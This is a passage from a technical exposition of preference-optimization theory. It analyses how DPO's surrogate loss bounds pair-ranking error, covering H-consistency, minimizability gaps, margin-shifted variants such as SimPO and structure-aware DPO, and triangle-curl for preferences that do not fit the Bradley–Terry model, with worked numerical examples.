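and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, puts this at $2(\eta-q)^2$ or more. Zhang derives the inequality for this case from a Taylor expansion, by which the divergence equals $(\eta-q)^2/(2p(1-p))$ for some $p$ between $\eta$ and $q$. Since $p(1-p)$ is never more than 1/4, the result follows.

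Together, the two steps show that the extra error on a pair is at most √2 times the square root of its extra loss. For example, if 70% of people prefer the first response and the model predicts 40%, the extra error is 0.4. The extra loss is 0.184, which gives a bound of 0.61. The last step averages over pairs. An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so the same bound holds between the average extra error and the average extra loss.

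If training brings the DPO loss to within 0.005 of its lowest possible value, the theorem guarantees that the pair error is at most √(2 × 0.005) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points, above its minimum. In the 75–25 example, the loss would be 0.567 and the pair error at most 35%, compared with a domination bound of 82% for the same loss.

Such a small excess in the loss can come with a ten-point increase in pair error. Suppose people split 55–45 on every pair and the model's margin for the majority's choice is always just below zero. The pair error is then 55% instead of 45%, and the loss is 0.693 instead of 0.688. Mistakes on close calls barely raise the surrogate loss, even though each one counts in full toward the pair error.

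The bound is tighter when there are few close calls. If every pair splits 75–25, a wrongly ordered pair has an excess loss of at least 0.131 and an excess error of 0.5. The excess error is then at most 0.5/0.131, or about 3.8, times the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.005 allows at most 1.9 percentage points of excess error instead of 10. Bartlett and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the exponent depends on how rare close calls are. To use it, a developer must know how often annotators are closely split, which can't be determined from the loss.

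Choosing another smooth loss would not remove the square root. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) proves that bounds for smooth losses of this kind all grow like a square root near zero. The hinge loss, which has a corner, avoids this. Its excess bounds the excess error directly, so an excess loss of 0.005 means at most half a percentage point of excess error. But Zhang points out that a model trained with the hinge loss has margins that cluster around 1 and −1 and don't reliably show how strongly people prefer one response.

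Theorem 4 is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows $\mathcal{L}^*$, the lowest possible loss. Suppose a training log shows a loss of 0.567 on held-out pairs. If people split 75–25 on every pair, the excess is 0.005 and the model is nearly as good as possible. If people always agree, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is zero, the excess is 0.567, and the theorem's bound on the excess error is more than 100%. Because the log is the same in both cases, a developer would need several independent labels for each pair to tell them apart, and most preference datasets have only one.

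The minimum in Theorem 4 is also taken over every function of a prompt and two responses. A network of limited size can represent only some of these functions, and no set of scores can represent certain patterns of preference. Training may therefore be unable to reduce the excess below some positive value.

A developer can measure the pair error by counting mistakes on held-out pairs, which is easier and more accurate than using either lemma. But counting can't establish what the calibration lemma does, that the pair error must approach its minimum if training drives the DPO loss towards $\mathcal{L}^*$.

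### The cost of chaining lemmas

A bound on pair error covers only comparisons. Deriving a result about the policy from it requires other lemmas, each of which may introduce another root.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, works out one such chain. Kallus keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption that people are more likely to choose a response the more its reward exceeds the other's, but lets that probability follow any increasing curve instead of only the logistic one. The target is the policy with the highest reward among those within a set distance of the reference policy.

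One of Kallus's methods compares pairs of responses by the margin of the second response over the first. This margin should be larger on pairs where people chose the second response than on pairs where they chose the first. The AUC, a standard measure of ranking quality, is the share of such comparisons where this holds. Kallus proves that if a policy's AUC is within $\delta$ of the best possible value, the error in its implicit reward, ignoring differences of scale, is at most of order $\sqrt{\delta}$. Kallus also proves that the distance between the policy and the target is at most proportional to that error, once the scale is adjusted to put the policy at the set distance from the reference.

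The AUC is a count, so its graph is a series of flat steps and gradient methods can't optimise it. In practice, the method therefore trains on a logistic loss of the sum of two pairs' margins, which Kallus calls pairs-of-pairs DPO. That substitution needs its own calibration lemma, and the one available for ranking also contains a square root:

$$\text{excess surrogate loss }\varepsilon\;\longrightarrow\;\text{AUC shortfall of order }\sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{policy error of order }\varepsilon^{1/4}$$

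If all the constants were 1, an excess of 0.0001 would correspond to an AUC shortfall of 0.01 and a policy error of 0.1. Halving the policy error would require reducing the excess to one-sixteenth of its size. The real constants could be much larger, since Kallus proves that they exist but gives no values.

The chain also depends on strong assumptions. The policy class must contain the target policy, the training pairs must cover the responses that the reference policy produces, and each response's reference probability must be either zero or at least some fixed minimum. Language models assign tiny probabilities to long responses, so that minimum would be tiny too.

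Kallus describes the fourth root as a conservative worst case that low-noise data could improve. He also warns that the main theorem about this method concerns the exact AUC, not the surrogate trained in the experiments. This difference mattered in simulations with ten possible responses and 1,000 preference pairs per run, where policies trained with pairs-of-pairs DPO earned less reward as the curve behind people's choices moved away from the logistic one. The theorem for the exact AUC doesn't require a logistic curve, but the surrogate reintroduces the logistic shape.

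### From the training sample to all pairs

The results so far concern averages over all possible pairs, but a developer trains on a finite sample. A large model can fit its training pairs almost perfectly and do much worse on new ones.

Wills and colleagues add this step in their Theorem 12. It bounds the excess DPO loss of a trained network by a sum of terms, two of which come from the finite sample. One measures how well the model class can fit random labels. The other, for $n$ pairs and a failure probability of $\alpha$, is

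$$2M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}},\qquad M=\log(1+e^{2B})$$

where the network's scores are clipped to lie between $-B$ and $B$. The clipping is necessary because without it a single pair could have an arbitrarily large loss.

With $B=1$, 10,000 pairs and 95% confidence, this term alone is 0.058, which Theorem 4 converts to 34 percentage points of pair error. Reducing the term to 0.005, and its contribution to 10 points, would take about 1.3 million pairs, and the other terms would still add to the error bound. The theorem also assumes that the pairs are independent, that people are never unanimous, and that training finds the lowest loss on the sample. If training doesn't reach that minimum, the shortfall is added to the bound. These conditions make the theorem more useful for showing where error comes from than for certifying a particular model.

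Im and Li bound the pair error directly rather than through the excess loss. They analyse a model after a limited number of training steps, while its loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. This is closer to how developers use DPO, since they often stop early to avoid overfitting. In one of their two noise models, each training label is flipped independently with probability $\epsilon$, but the pair error is measured against the correct labels.

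This kind of noise raises the lowest possible DPO loss, which makes the domination bound useless. But if $\epsilon$ is below one half, the noise does not change which response gets the majority of labels. With enough labels, a model can therefore learn the right order even if many of them are wrong.

Im and Li obtain a bound by making strong assumptions about the model's internal representation of prompts, the list of $d$ numbers from which its last layer computes the output. They assume that these representations form two clusters on a sphere. In one cluster people prefer a certain answer, and in the other they prefer the alternative. If the clusters are far enough apart, then with high probability the pair error is at most

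$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ measures how tightly the clusters are concentrated and $c$ is an unspecified constant. The bound holds for noise rates up to one half minus a quantity that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training pairs.

The result depends heavily on $\gamma$. Im and Li's simulations use $d=512$ and $\gamma$ from 1/8 to 2. At $\gamma=1$, the exponential factor is about $10^{-15}$, so the guaranteed pair error is practically zero. At $\gamma=1/8$, the factor is 0.47, so the guarantee is hardly better than guessing even if $c$ is 1.

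To test the theory on a language model, Im and Li fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements about how an AI system might behave, and flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels. On the set about willingness to make acausal trades, the average representations of the two clusters were 18.3 apart, and accuracy held up well as the noise increased. On the set about a desire to remove safety precautions, they were only 5.1 apart, and accuracy declined sooner. This pattern agrees with the theory, but the theorem covers only a choice between two one-token answers, so it gives no bound for pairs of full-length responses, such as the customer-service agent's refusals and refunds.

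## Whether the link holds for a restricted class of models

The square-root bound measures the excess DPO loss from the lowest value any function can reach. Wills and colleagues note that the bound still holds for a restricted class of models, but it is of little use for a network that can't get near that value even with perfect training.

Suppose a very simple model can only score a response by its length, as a number $w$ times the number of sentences, and training chooses $w$. In 90% of the pairs, everyone prefers a response that is one sentence longer than the other. In the remaining 10%, everyone prefers a response that is 20 sentences shorter. Any positive $w$ orders 90% of the pairs correctly, but it gives the others a margin of $-20w$, and the logistic loss penalises large negative margins heavily. The average loss is

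$$0.9\log(1+e^{-w})+0.1\log(1+e^{20w})$$

and its minimum is at $w=-0.06$. The loss there is 0.678, a little below the untrained model's 0.693, but the pair error is 90%. Perfect optimisation has raised the pair error from 50% to 90%, although the class contains models with a pair error of 10%. The square-root bound still holds. Since everyone agrees on every pair, the lowest loss over all functions is zero, the excess is 0.678, and the bound exceeds 100%.

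The length model can't order all the pairs correctly, but a similar failure can occur even when the class contains a perfect decision rule. Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe construct such a case in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*. In their example, the two kinds of classification mistake are weighted differently, and the best boundary between the classes is a slanted straight line, which a linear model can represent. But the linear model with the lowest logistic loss uses only one of the two input features, so its boundary is vertical, and changing the decision threshold moves the line without tilting it. The problem disappears in this example if the two mistakes count equally, as they do in pair error.

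### H-consistency and the minimizability gap

Theorists write $\mathcal{H}$ for the model class. A surrogate is H-consistent if, whenever its value approaches the best that any model in the class can reach, the true loss also approaches the best in the class. An H-consistency bound puts numbers on this. With $T^*_{\mathcal{H}}$ and $S^*_{\mathcal{H}}$ for the lowest true loss and the lowest surrogate loss within the class, it has the form

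$$T(f)-T^*_{\mathcal{H}}\le g\big(S(f)-S^*_{\mathcal{H}}\big)\quad\text{for every } f \text{ in } \mathcal{H}$$

Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022) studied such bounds in *H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers*. Zhong recounts that Long and Servedio argued for the underlying idea in 2013, after finding that some losses consistent only for a restricted class could perform much better than a loss consistent over all functions.

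The length model shows that this form of the inequality is too simple. At $w=-0.06$ the excess loss within the class is zero, but the excess pair error is 80 percentage points, so no function with $g(0)=0$ can satisfy the inequality. This happens because the model must use the same $w$ for all pairs. A developer who could choose a separate $w$ for each pair could push the loss on every pair towards zero.

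The minimizability gap measures this difference. It is the lowest average loss that a single model in the class can reach, minus the average that would result from choosing the best model separately for each pair. In the example, the gap is 0.678 for the DPO loss and 0.1 for the pair error. H-consistency bounds usually include both gaps:

$$T(f)-T^*_{\mathcal{H}}+M_T\le g\big(S(f)-S^*_{\mathcal{H}}+M_S\big)$$

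A large gap $M_S$ weakens the guarantee because the right-hand side stays large even after perfect training. The gap depends on the class and on the unknown distribution of the data, and Zhong considers it hopeless to estimate or reduce. For the DPO loss, the gap is zero if the class contains every function. Mohri and Zhong show that it is also zero if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the class contains the true reward.

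If, for each pair taken alone, some model in the class can reach any desired margin, then the best values for single pairs are the same over the class as over all functions. The inequality with gaps is then the square-root bound in different notation. A worse failure therefore requires pairs on which no model in the class can produce a sizeable margin.

### A pair that no model can separate

Mohri and Zhong use such pairs to prove their negative result, Theorem 4.3 of *Mind the Gap*. The theorem extends one from *H-Consistency Bounds for Pairwise Misranking Loss Surrogates* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023), which shows that ranking with linear models or neural networks has no meaningful H-consistency bound.

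The theorem requires the model class to be regular. For any prompt and any two responses, some model in the class must rank the responses correctly, whichever order is correct. The class must also contain the zero function, which gives every response the same score. In DPO this is the reference policy, whose implicit rewards are all zero. *Mind the Gap* defines pair error so that equal scores count as a preference for the response listed first.

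The last premise is equicontinuity, which normally means that for any chosen amount, a small enough change in the input changes the output of every function in the class by less than that amount. Mohri and Zhong require only that for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a prompt with two different responses whose scores differ by less than $\varepsilon$ under every model in the class. They have in mind near-synonyms such as "I can't refund this order" and "I cannot refund this order". This condition is weaker, so a negative result based on it covers more classes.

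The proof uses a dataset with only one pair. Take two responses whose scores never differ by more than 0.01, list them in some order, and suppose that everyone prefers the one listed second. With $\beta=1$, the argument goes as follows:

1. By regularity, some model in the class orders the pair correctly, so the lowest pair error in the class is zero.
2. The zero function produces a tie, which counts as a preference for the response listed first. Its pair error is 100%.
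3. The DPO loss of the zero function is log 2, or 0.693.
4. No model in the class has a margin above 0.01, so none has a loss below $\log(1+e^{-0.01})$, or 0.688.

The zero function's loss is therefore within 0.005 of the best in the class, although its pair error is the worst possible. Both minimizability gaps are zero because there is only one pair. Shrinking 0.01 toward zero also shrinks the excess loss toward zero, while the excess error stays at 100%. A bound $g$ that holds for every distribution and is continuous at zero must then satisfy $g(0)\ge 1$, so it never excludes a pair error of 100%.

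The tie convention makes the proof shorter but isn't essential. If a tie counts as half an error, the same argument gives 50% instead of 100%. Replacing the zero function with a model that prefers the wrong response by a tiny margin restores the 100%. Regularity guarantees that such a model exists, and its loss is at most 0.01 above the best in the class.

### What the counterexample leaves standing

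Every model in the one-pair example has a DPO loss between 0.688 and 0.698, which is far from zero. The excess loss within the class is small because all its models have nearly the same loss, whether or not they order the pair correctly.

The domination lemma therefore still holds. It bounds the zero function's pair error by 0.693/0.693, or 100%, which is the actual error. For the best model in the class, it gives a bound of 99%, which is true but useless. The square-root bound also holds, because the lowest loss over all functions is zero on this pair and the excess is 0.693.

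The abstract of *Mind the Gap* claims more than the theorem proves: "Minimizing the surrogate loss to zero can leave the true ranking error arbitrarily high." Taken literally, this is false for DPO, since a loss of 0.01 limits the pair error to 1.4%. An inequality later in the paper also contradicts the literal reading, since it bounds the pair error by a multiple of the surrogate loss. In a lay summary for the conference, Mohri and Zhong similarly describe a model that seems to perform perfectly on the surrogate while ranking responses wrongly. Their discussion directly after the proof is accurate, because it refers to the estimation error, the excess within the class.

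The theorem implies that a developer can't infer anything about the pair error from the fact that a network has reached its lowest achievable DPO loss. Suppose a DPO run levels off at 0.69, and the developer has good reason to think that this network can't do better on these data. The network may still have ordered many pairs wrongly by tiny margins, which the developer could detect by counting mistakes on held-out pairs.

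It is less clear whether language models meet the premises, which require a common limit on how strongly the models in the class can separate a pair. Mohri and Zhong argue that language models qualify because they are continuous functions, but the continuity of each model doesn't guarantee a common limit. For example, linear scores $w\cdot x$ are continuous for every $w$, yet if $w$ can be as large as we like, then for any two different inputs, some model separates them by a margin of a million. In *Ranking with Abstention*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) verify standard equicontinuity for linear models and small networks whose weights have a fixed maximum size.

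The premises also conflict if the set of prompts and responses is finite, as it is for a model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length. By regularity, for each pair, some model separates it by a positive amount. With finitely many pairs, one of these amounts is the smallest, and the condition fails for any $\varepsilon$ below it. But the problem can persist in practice. If no model separates the hardest pair by more than 0.01, a valid bound must still allow total failure at an excess loss of 0.005.

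The damage from such pairs depends on how common they are. The theorem concerns bounds that hold for every distribution, including one that consists entirely of inseparable pairs. If only 2% of a dataset's pairs are inseparable, they can add at most 2 percentage points to the pair error. They may also matter little for the audited loss if the two responses are equally harmless. They are dangerous when the network can hardly distinguish the two responses but the audit can, as with two long answers that differ in a single digit.

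Mao and colleagues tested for the problem on images. They used an exponential surrogate to train a standard image network to rank pairs of small photographs from CIFAR-10 by the order of their category labels, and tested it on 10,000 pairs. They then let it abstain, for a fixed penalty, on pairs of images closer together than some threshold. Below a threshold of 0.3, there were no pairs to abstain on. At 0.7, with a penalty of 0.1, the average loss fell from 8.33% to 8.25%, a change smaller than the variation between runs. The losses at different penalties imply that the network abstained on about 7% of pairs and would have misranked about 11% of those, compared with 8% of the rest. Close pairs were somewhat harder, but the error on them was far below the theoretical worst case.

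Abstention also restores the link in theory. Once the model abstains on close pairs, the class can separate every remaining pair by some minimum margin, and Mao and colleagues prove H-consistency bounds that depend on that margin. For the hinge loss and a minimum margin of 0.5, the excess error is at most twice the excess surrogate loss, apart from the minimizability gaps. But a deployed language model still has to give one of the two responses, even if a ranking model could decline to compare them.

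### Hard margins and finite data

Mohri and Zhong's own first repair, Theorem 5.1, restricts the class to models that separate every pair by at least $\gamma$. The class must also contain models that separate each pair by exactly $\gamma$ in either direction. For DPO, with $\gamma$ measured as a difference in log-ratios before multiplication by $\beta$, the bound is

$$\text{excess pair error}\le\frac{1}{\beta\gamma}\,\times\,\text{excess DPO loss}$$

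where both excesses include their minimizability gaps. To prove it, take a pair on which a share $\eta$ of people, more than half, prefer the first response. A model that orders the pair wrongly has a margin of $-\beta\gamma$ or less, so its average loss is at least

$$\eta\log(1+e^{\beta\gamma})+(1-\eta)\log(1+e^{-\beta\gamma})$$

A model with a margin of $+\beta\gamma$ has the same loss, but with $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ swapped. The two losses differ by $(2\eta-1)\beta\gamma$, and the excess error on the pair is $2\eta-1$. Dividing one by the other gives the coefficient.

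With $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=5$, the coefficient is 2, so an excess loss of 0.005 limits excess pair error to 1 percentage point, compared with 10 points under the square-root bound. With $\gamma=0.1$, the coefficient is 100, and the limit rises to 50 points for the same excess loss. The bound becomes useless as $\gamma$ approaches zero, which is consistent with Theorem 4.3.

A minimum margin raises the lowest achievable loss where people are closely divided. If they split 55–45, the best margin is 0.2 and the lowest loss is 0.688. A model that must have a margin of at least 0.5 has a loss of at least 0.699 even when it orders the pair correctly, which is worse than the untrained model's loss. The theorem measures excess loss from 0.699 rather than 0.688.

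The larger difficulty is that continuous networks can't keep a hard margin. Suppose the rules allow refunds within 30 days of purchase. The customer-service agent should prefer granting the refund when the prompt mentions 10 days and refusing it when the prompt mentions 90. If the network's input can change continuously from the first prompt to the second, the score difference between granting and refusing must pass through zero. Mohri and Zhong acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to models whose preferences never change with the prompt, or whose outputs jump, such as decision trees. Real prompts are discrete, so a network could in principle jump past zero between them, but DPO doesn't enforce this. DPO training also starts outside the permitted class, because the reference policy gives every pair a margin of zero.

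Theorem 5.5 assumes that there are finitely many pairs, that the preference on each is certain and free of contradictions, and that some setting of the network's parameters orders them all correctly. The class must also allow the network's logits, the raw scores from which it computes probabilities, to be scaled up by any factor. Multiplying a correct model's logits by larger and larger numbers then increases every margin without limit, so the DPO loss approaches zero.

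If such data contains 10,000 equally weighted pairs, the domination lemma implies that each wrongly ordered pair adds at least 0.693/10,000, or 0.0000693, to the average loss. If the loss is below that, every pair must be in the right order. But this covers only the pairs in the finite set, so a model with a loss that low on its training data can still make mistakes on new pairs.

It is also unrealistic to assume that preferences are certain. If people split 75–25 between two responses, the loss can't fall below 0.562, and scaling up the margins makes the loss grow without limit. Free scaling also conflicts with Theorem 4.3, because a model that separates a pair slightly can then separate it by any amount. The two theorems therefore describe different classes of models, although Mohri and Zhong apply both to language models. The negative theorem fits networks with limited weights, while the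 finite-data theorem fits networks without that limit.

### Shifting the loss

A softer approach changes the loss instead of restricting the model class. A margin-shifted loss subtracts a target margin $\gamma$ from the actual margin $m$, so the DPO loss becomes $-\log\sigma(m-\gamma)$, with $\gamma$ now on the same scale as $m$. Correctly ordered pairs still have a substantial loss until their margin is well above the target.

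Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) introduced such a target in *SimPO*, a variant of DPO without a reference policy. SimPO scores a response by $\beta$ times its average log-probability per token. With $\beta=2$ and averages of −1.0 for the preferred response and −1.3 for the rejected one, the margin is 0.6 and the ordinary logistic loss is 0.44. A target of 1 raises the loss to 0.91 and the pair's weight in the update from 0.35 to 0.60. Meng and colleagues recommend $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and a target between 0.5 and 1.5.

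SimPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was up to 6.4 percentage points higher than DPO's. The gain can't be attributed to the target margin alone, because SimPO also changes the score. Later methods vary the target margin from pair to pair. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) reports that its version of SimPO raised a Qwen2.5 model's length-adjusted win rate from 34.1% to 39.0%, though the unadjusted rate rose only from 33.3% to 34.3%. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), the target margin is large where the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response and close to zero where it favours the preferred one.

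Mohri and Zhong regard their Theorem 6.2 as a justification for targets of this kind. Its proof is the domination argument with a shift. If a pair is in the wrong order, its margin is zero or less, so its shifted loss is at least $\log(1+e^{\gamma})$. Dividing by that number gives

$$E_{\text{pair}}\le\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(m-\gamma)\big]}{\log(1+e^{\gamma})}$$

The theorem states the same inequality in terms of excesses, which requires an extra term called the margin approximation gap. This gap is the average of the lowest shifted loss the class can reach on each pair, divided by $\log(1+e^{\gamma})$, minus the corresponding average for the pair error. Adding up the terms cancels the best values and leaves the inequality above.

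At $\gamma=0$, this is the domination lemma for ordinary DPO. Contrary to Mohri and Zhong's claim, Theorem 6.2 therefore doesn't show that a positive target is necessary for a guarantee. For a given model, a target can weaken the bound. A pair with a margin of 2 contributes 18% without a target and 24% with a target of 1. Badly misordered pairs contribute less with a target, so the overall effect depends on the mix of pairs.

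The shift also doesn't fix the one-pair counterexample. If no model can produce a margin above 0.01, the approximation gap is 99% at a target of 1, about the same as without a target. Mohri and Zhong prove more generally that if the largest margin a class can produce is $K$ and the target exceeds $K$, the gap has a positive minimum even when the class contains a perfect ranker. For the logistic loss with $K=1$ and a target of 3, that minimum is 70%.

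Other losses have a lower minimum, such as 42% in the same case for the cubic hinge loss, $\max(0,1-u)^3$, where $u$ is the shifted margin. To test this, Mohri and Zhong trained deliberately small adaptations of a model on HH-RLHF with a target of 1. After 550 steps, ranking accuracy was 71.6% for the logistic loss, 94.5% for IPO's squared loss and 99.7% for the cubic hinge. If more than a quarter of this dataset's labels are noisy, 99.7% is hardly possible on new pairs. These accuracies more likely show how quickly each loss makes a model fit its training labels, including the wrong ones.

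### Structure-aware DPO and its experiments

Mohri and Zhong object to a uniform target because it demands the same separation for two near-synonyms as for two entirely different answers. Their alternative, structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), makes the target proportional to the distance between the responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SA-DPO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(m-\tau\,\Delta(y,y')\big)\big]$$

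Here $\Delta$ can be the distance between numerical representations of the two texts' meanings. In the main experiments $\tau$ was about 3.4, so a distance of 0.02 gave a target of 0.07 and a distance of 0.5 gave 1.7. The accompanying theorem again relies on domination, but for a loss that divides each pair's term by that pair's $\log(1+e^{\tau\Delta})$. The training objective omits this division, so it has only the weaker constant of ordinary DPO, 1/log 2.

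In a small test on 100 pairs of almost identical responses, Llama-3-8B, an open model, reached a loss of 0.170 with DPO and 0.003 with SA-DPO. Mohri and Zhong attribute the difference to the relaxed target for near-synonyms. But ordinary DPO has no target to relax, and SA-DPO becomes ordinary DPO as the distance shrinks to zero. The average margins were about 1.7 for DPO and 6.3 for SA-DPO, so SA-DPO separated the near-synonyms more strongly. Both margins show that this network can separate such pairs easily, so they aren't examples of the inseparable pairs in Theorem 4.3.

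For the larger comparisons, Mohri and Zhong trained Llama-3-8B on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, a smaller mixture of preference data. They compared SA-DPO with DPO and SimPO. They chose SimPO's target of 0.7 by a search on held-out data, then set $\tau$ so that SA-DPO's average target matched it. The table gives average ranking accuracy over five runs, with test pairs divided at the median distance.

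| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, more distinct half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, more similar half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Argilla, more distinct half | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Argilla, more similar half | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

The third row is the best evidence for the theory. Disagreement between annotators can't explain all of DPO's errors there, because the same network's accuracy on the pairs was 11 percentage points higher after SA-DPO training. DPO therefore left considerable excess error within the class. It is less certain that the varying target made the difference, because SimPO has a fixed target but also a different score, and the comparison doesn't include a version of DPO with a fixed target of 0.7.

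Mohri and Zhong also compared generated responses on 200 conversational prompts, using a small model called PairRM as the judge. The Qwen model trained with SA-DPO won 58.5% of comparisons with the one trained with DPO. They made no such comparison with SimPO. If the prompts are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 65%, so the advantage is probably real but may be small.

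This win rate supports SA-DPO as a training method, at least when PairRM is the judge. It can't confirm the explanation for DPO's errors, because any change that improved the responses, such as a stronger push on each pair, could have produced it. A direct test would check whether DPO's mistakes concentrate on pairs that the network scores almost equally, and whether they persist when DPO's loss is close to the lowest the network can reach. Ranking pairs more accurately also doesn't reliably raise the win rate. When Meng and colleagues raised SimPO's target margin, accuracy on held-out pairs kept increasing, while the win rate first rose and then fell.

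## Preferences and rewards that DPO's scores cannot represent

A stronger network or a different loss can help when a model barely distinguishes between two responses. Two other sources of error remain even with unlimited preference data. People's choices may follow a pattern that no set of scores can reproduce, or the right scores may exist but no setting of the policy's parameters produces them as implicit rewards.

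### Triangle-curl

Let $\eta$ be the share of people who prefer response $y$ to response $y'$, and let $f(y,y')=\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ be the log-odds of that preference. DPO predicts the log-odds with its margin, which is a difference between two scores. Such differences cancel around any three responses:

$$(s_A-s_B)+(s_B-s_C)+(s_C-s_A)=0$$

People's actual log-odds may not cancel. Wills and colleagues call the sum $f(A,B)+f(B,C)+f(C,A)$ the curl, and define triangle-curl as its average square:

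$$\mathcal{I}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(Y_1,Y_2)+f(Y_2,Y_3)+f(Y_3,Y_1)\big)^2\Big]$$

The average is over prompts and three independent draws from the response distribution. Triangle-curl is zero exactly when choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The cancellation above shows that Bradley–Terry choices give zero triangle-curl. Conversely, if every curl is zero, we can fix any response $y_0$ and give each response $y$ the score $f(y,y_0)$. The differences between these scores then equal the log-odds, as the model requires.

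*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example of cyclic preferences. Two thirds of people prefer response A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Three annotators with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB can produce this pattern. Each log-odds is log 2, so the curl is 3 log 2, or 2.08, and its square is 4.32. If the three responses are equally common, three draws are all different with probability 2/9. The curl is zero whenever a response repeats, so the triangle-curl is 4.32 × 2/9, or 0.96.

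Preferences can violate the Bradley–Terry model without forming a cycle. Suppose response A refuses a refund and explains why, B refuses in one line, and C is the same line with a spelling mistake. Sixty percent of people want the explanation, so they prefer A to both B and C. The other 40% prefer both B and C to A, and 90% of all people prefer B to C. The majority therefore ranks the responses A, B, C. But under the Bradley–Terry model, if 60% prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, then 93% must prefer A to C, and here only 60% do. The log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.41, 2.20 and −0.41, so the curl is 2.20 and the triangle-curl is 1.07, which is higher than the cycle's.

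DPO gets the order wrong in this example, even with unlimited data and a network that can produce any scores. The scores with the lowest loss predict that only 46% of people prefer A to B, so they put B first. When all pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores rank responses by the share of comparisons they win, and B wins 65% of its comparisons while A wins 60%. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model capturing the preferences exists if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. There is no cycle here, so scores in the majority's order exist, but they don't minimize the logistic loss.

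### How much loss triangle-curl causes

Theorem 9 of Wills and colleagues bounds the lowest excess DPO loss that a class of scores $\mathcal{S}$ can reach:

$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,\mathcal{I}\;\le\;\inf_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\big(\mathcal{L}(s)-\mathcal{L}^*\big)\;\le\;\frac18\inf_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_s-\Delta_{s^*})^2\big]+\frac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I}$$

Here $\Delta_s$ is the difference between two responses' scores, and $s^*$ scores each response by its average log-odds against a random other response. No other scores have differences closer to the true log-odds in mean square, and the remaining squared error is $\mathcal{I}/3$. The logistic loss has curvature at most 1/4, so its excess is at most one eighth of the squared error, which gives the factor 1/24.

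The upper bound assumes that people are never unanimous, that the order in which they see two responses doesn't affect their choice, and that both responses in a pair come independently from the same distribution. The lower bound also requires all true and predicted shares to lie strictly between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, which keeps the curvature above $\delta^2$.

The following comparison of the bounds with the exact values for the two examples assumes that the class can represent any scores within the permitted range and that $\delta$ is as large as the shares allow. The averages include pairs in which the same response is drawn twice, which contribute zero.

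| | Cycle | Consistent order |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle-curl | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| Lower bound on excess loss | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Actual lowest excess loss | 0.038 | 0.032 |
| Upper bound on excess loss | 0.040 | 0.045 |

In the preference cycle, the best scores are all equal, so DPO leaves the reference policy unchanged. For this triangle-curl, the calibration inequality allows up to 28 percentage points of excess pair error, and the actual excess is 11 points.

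Theorem 11 applies these bounds to neural networks. A large enough network can bring the first term of the upper bound arbitrarily close to zero, but the triangle-curl term stays. If scores are clipped to lie between $-B$ and $B$, the lower bound keeps the excess loss above zero at any network size. But this guaranteed minimum can be tiny, because $\delta$ must be below $\sigma(-2B)$. With $B=5$, the guaranteed minimum for the cycle is less than a billionth, while the actual excess is 0.038.

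Theorem 12, whose two sampling terms appeared in the discussion of calibration, gives a bound that holds with high probability for a network trained on a finite sample:

$$\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^*\le C\,(LN)^{-4\kappa/d}+\frac{\mathcal{I}}{24}+\text{sampling terms}$$

In the first term, $L$ and $N$ set the network's depth and width, $d$ is the number of input dimensions, and $\kappa$, at most 1, describes the smoothness of $s^*$. The theorem assumes that $s^*$ is smooth in this sense and bounded by $B$. More data shrinks the sampling terms and a larger network slowly shrinks the first term, but neither affects $\mathcal{I}/24$. With $d=1{,}000$ and $\kappa=1$, doubling both depth and width reduces the first term by less than 1%.

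Estimating triangle-curl requires repeated labels on all three pairs of a triple, which ordinary preference datasets don't have. Wills and colleagues leave an estimator to future work.

Dong and colleagues split the excess loss into two parts that depend on the model's internal representation of responses. Information loss occurs when the representation treats different responses as identical, and agreement cost is the remaining mismatch between preferences and scores. A richer representation reduces the information loss but can increase the agreement cost by exposing more cycles. In the cycle example, the excess loss is 0.038 whether the representation merges A and C or distinguishes all three responses, but it is entirely information loss in the first case and entirely agreement cost in the second.

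In experiments on the preference datasets Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench, Dong and colleagues found that the total was often lowest at an intermediate representation size. Cycles alone can't explain the rise at larger sizes, which more likely comes from limits on the scores or from training. If a richer representation keeps all the old distinctions and the scores are unrestricted, the old scores are still available, so the lowest achievable loss can't rise.

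### Pooling people with different preferences

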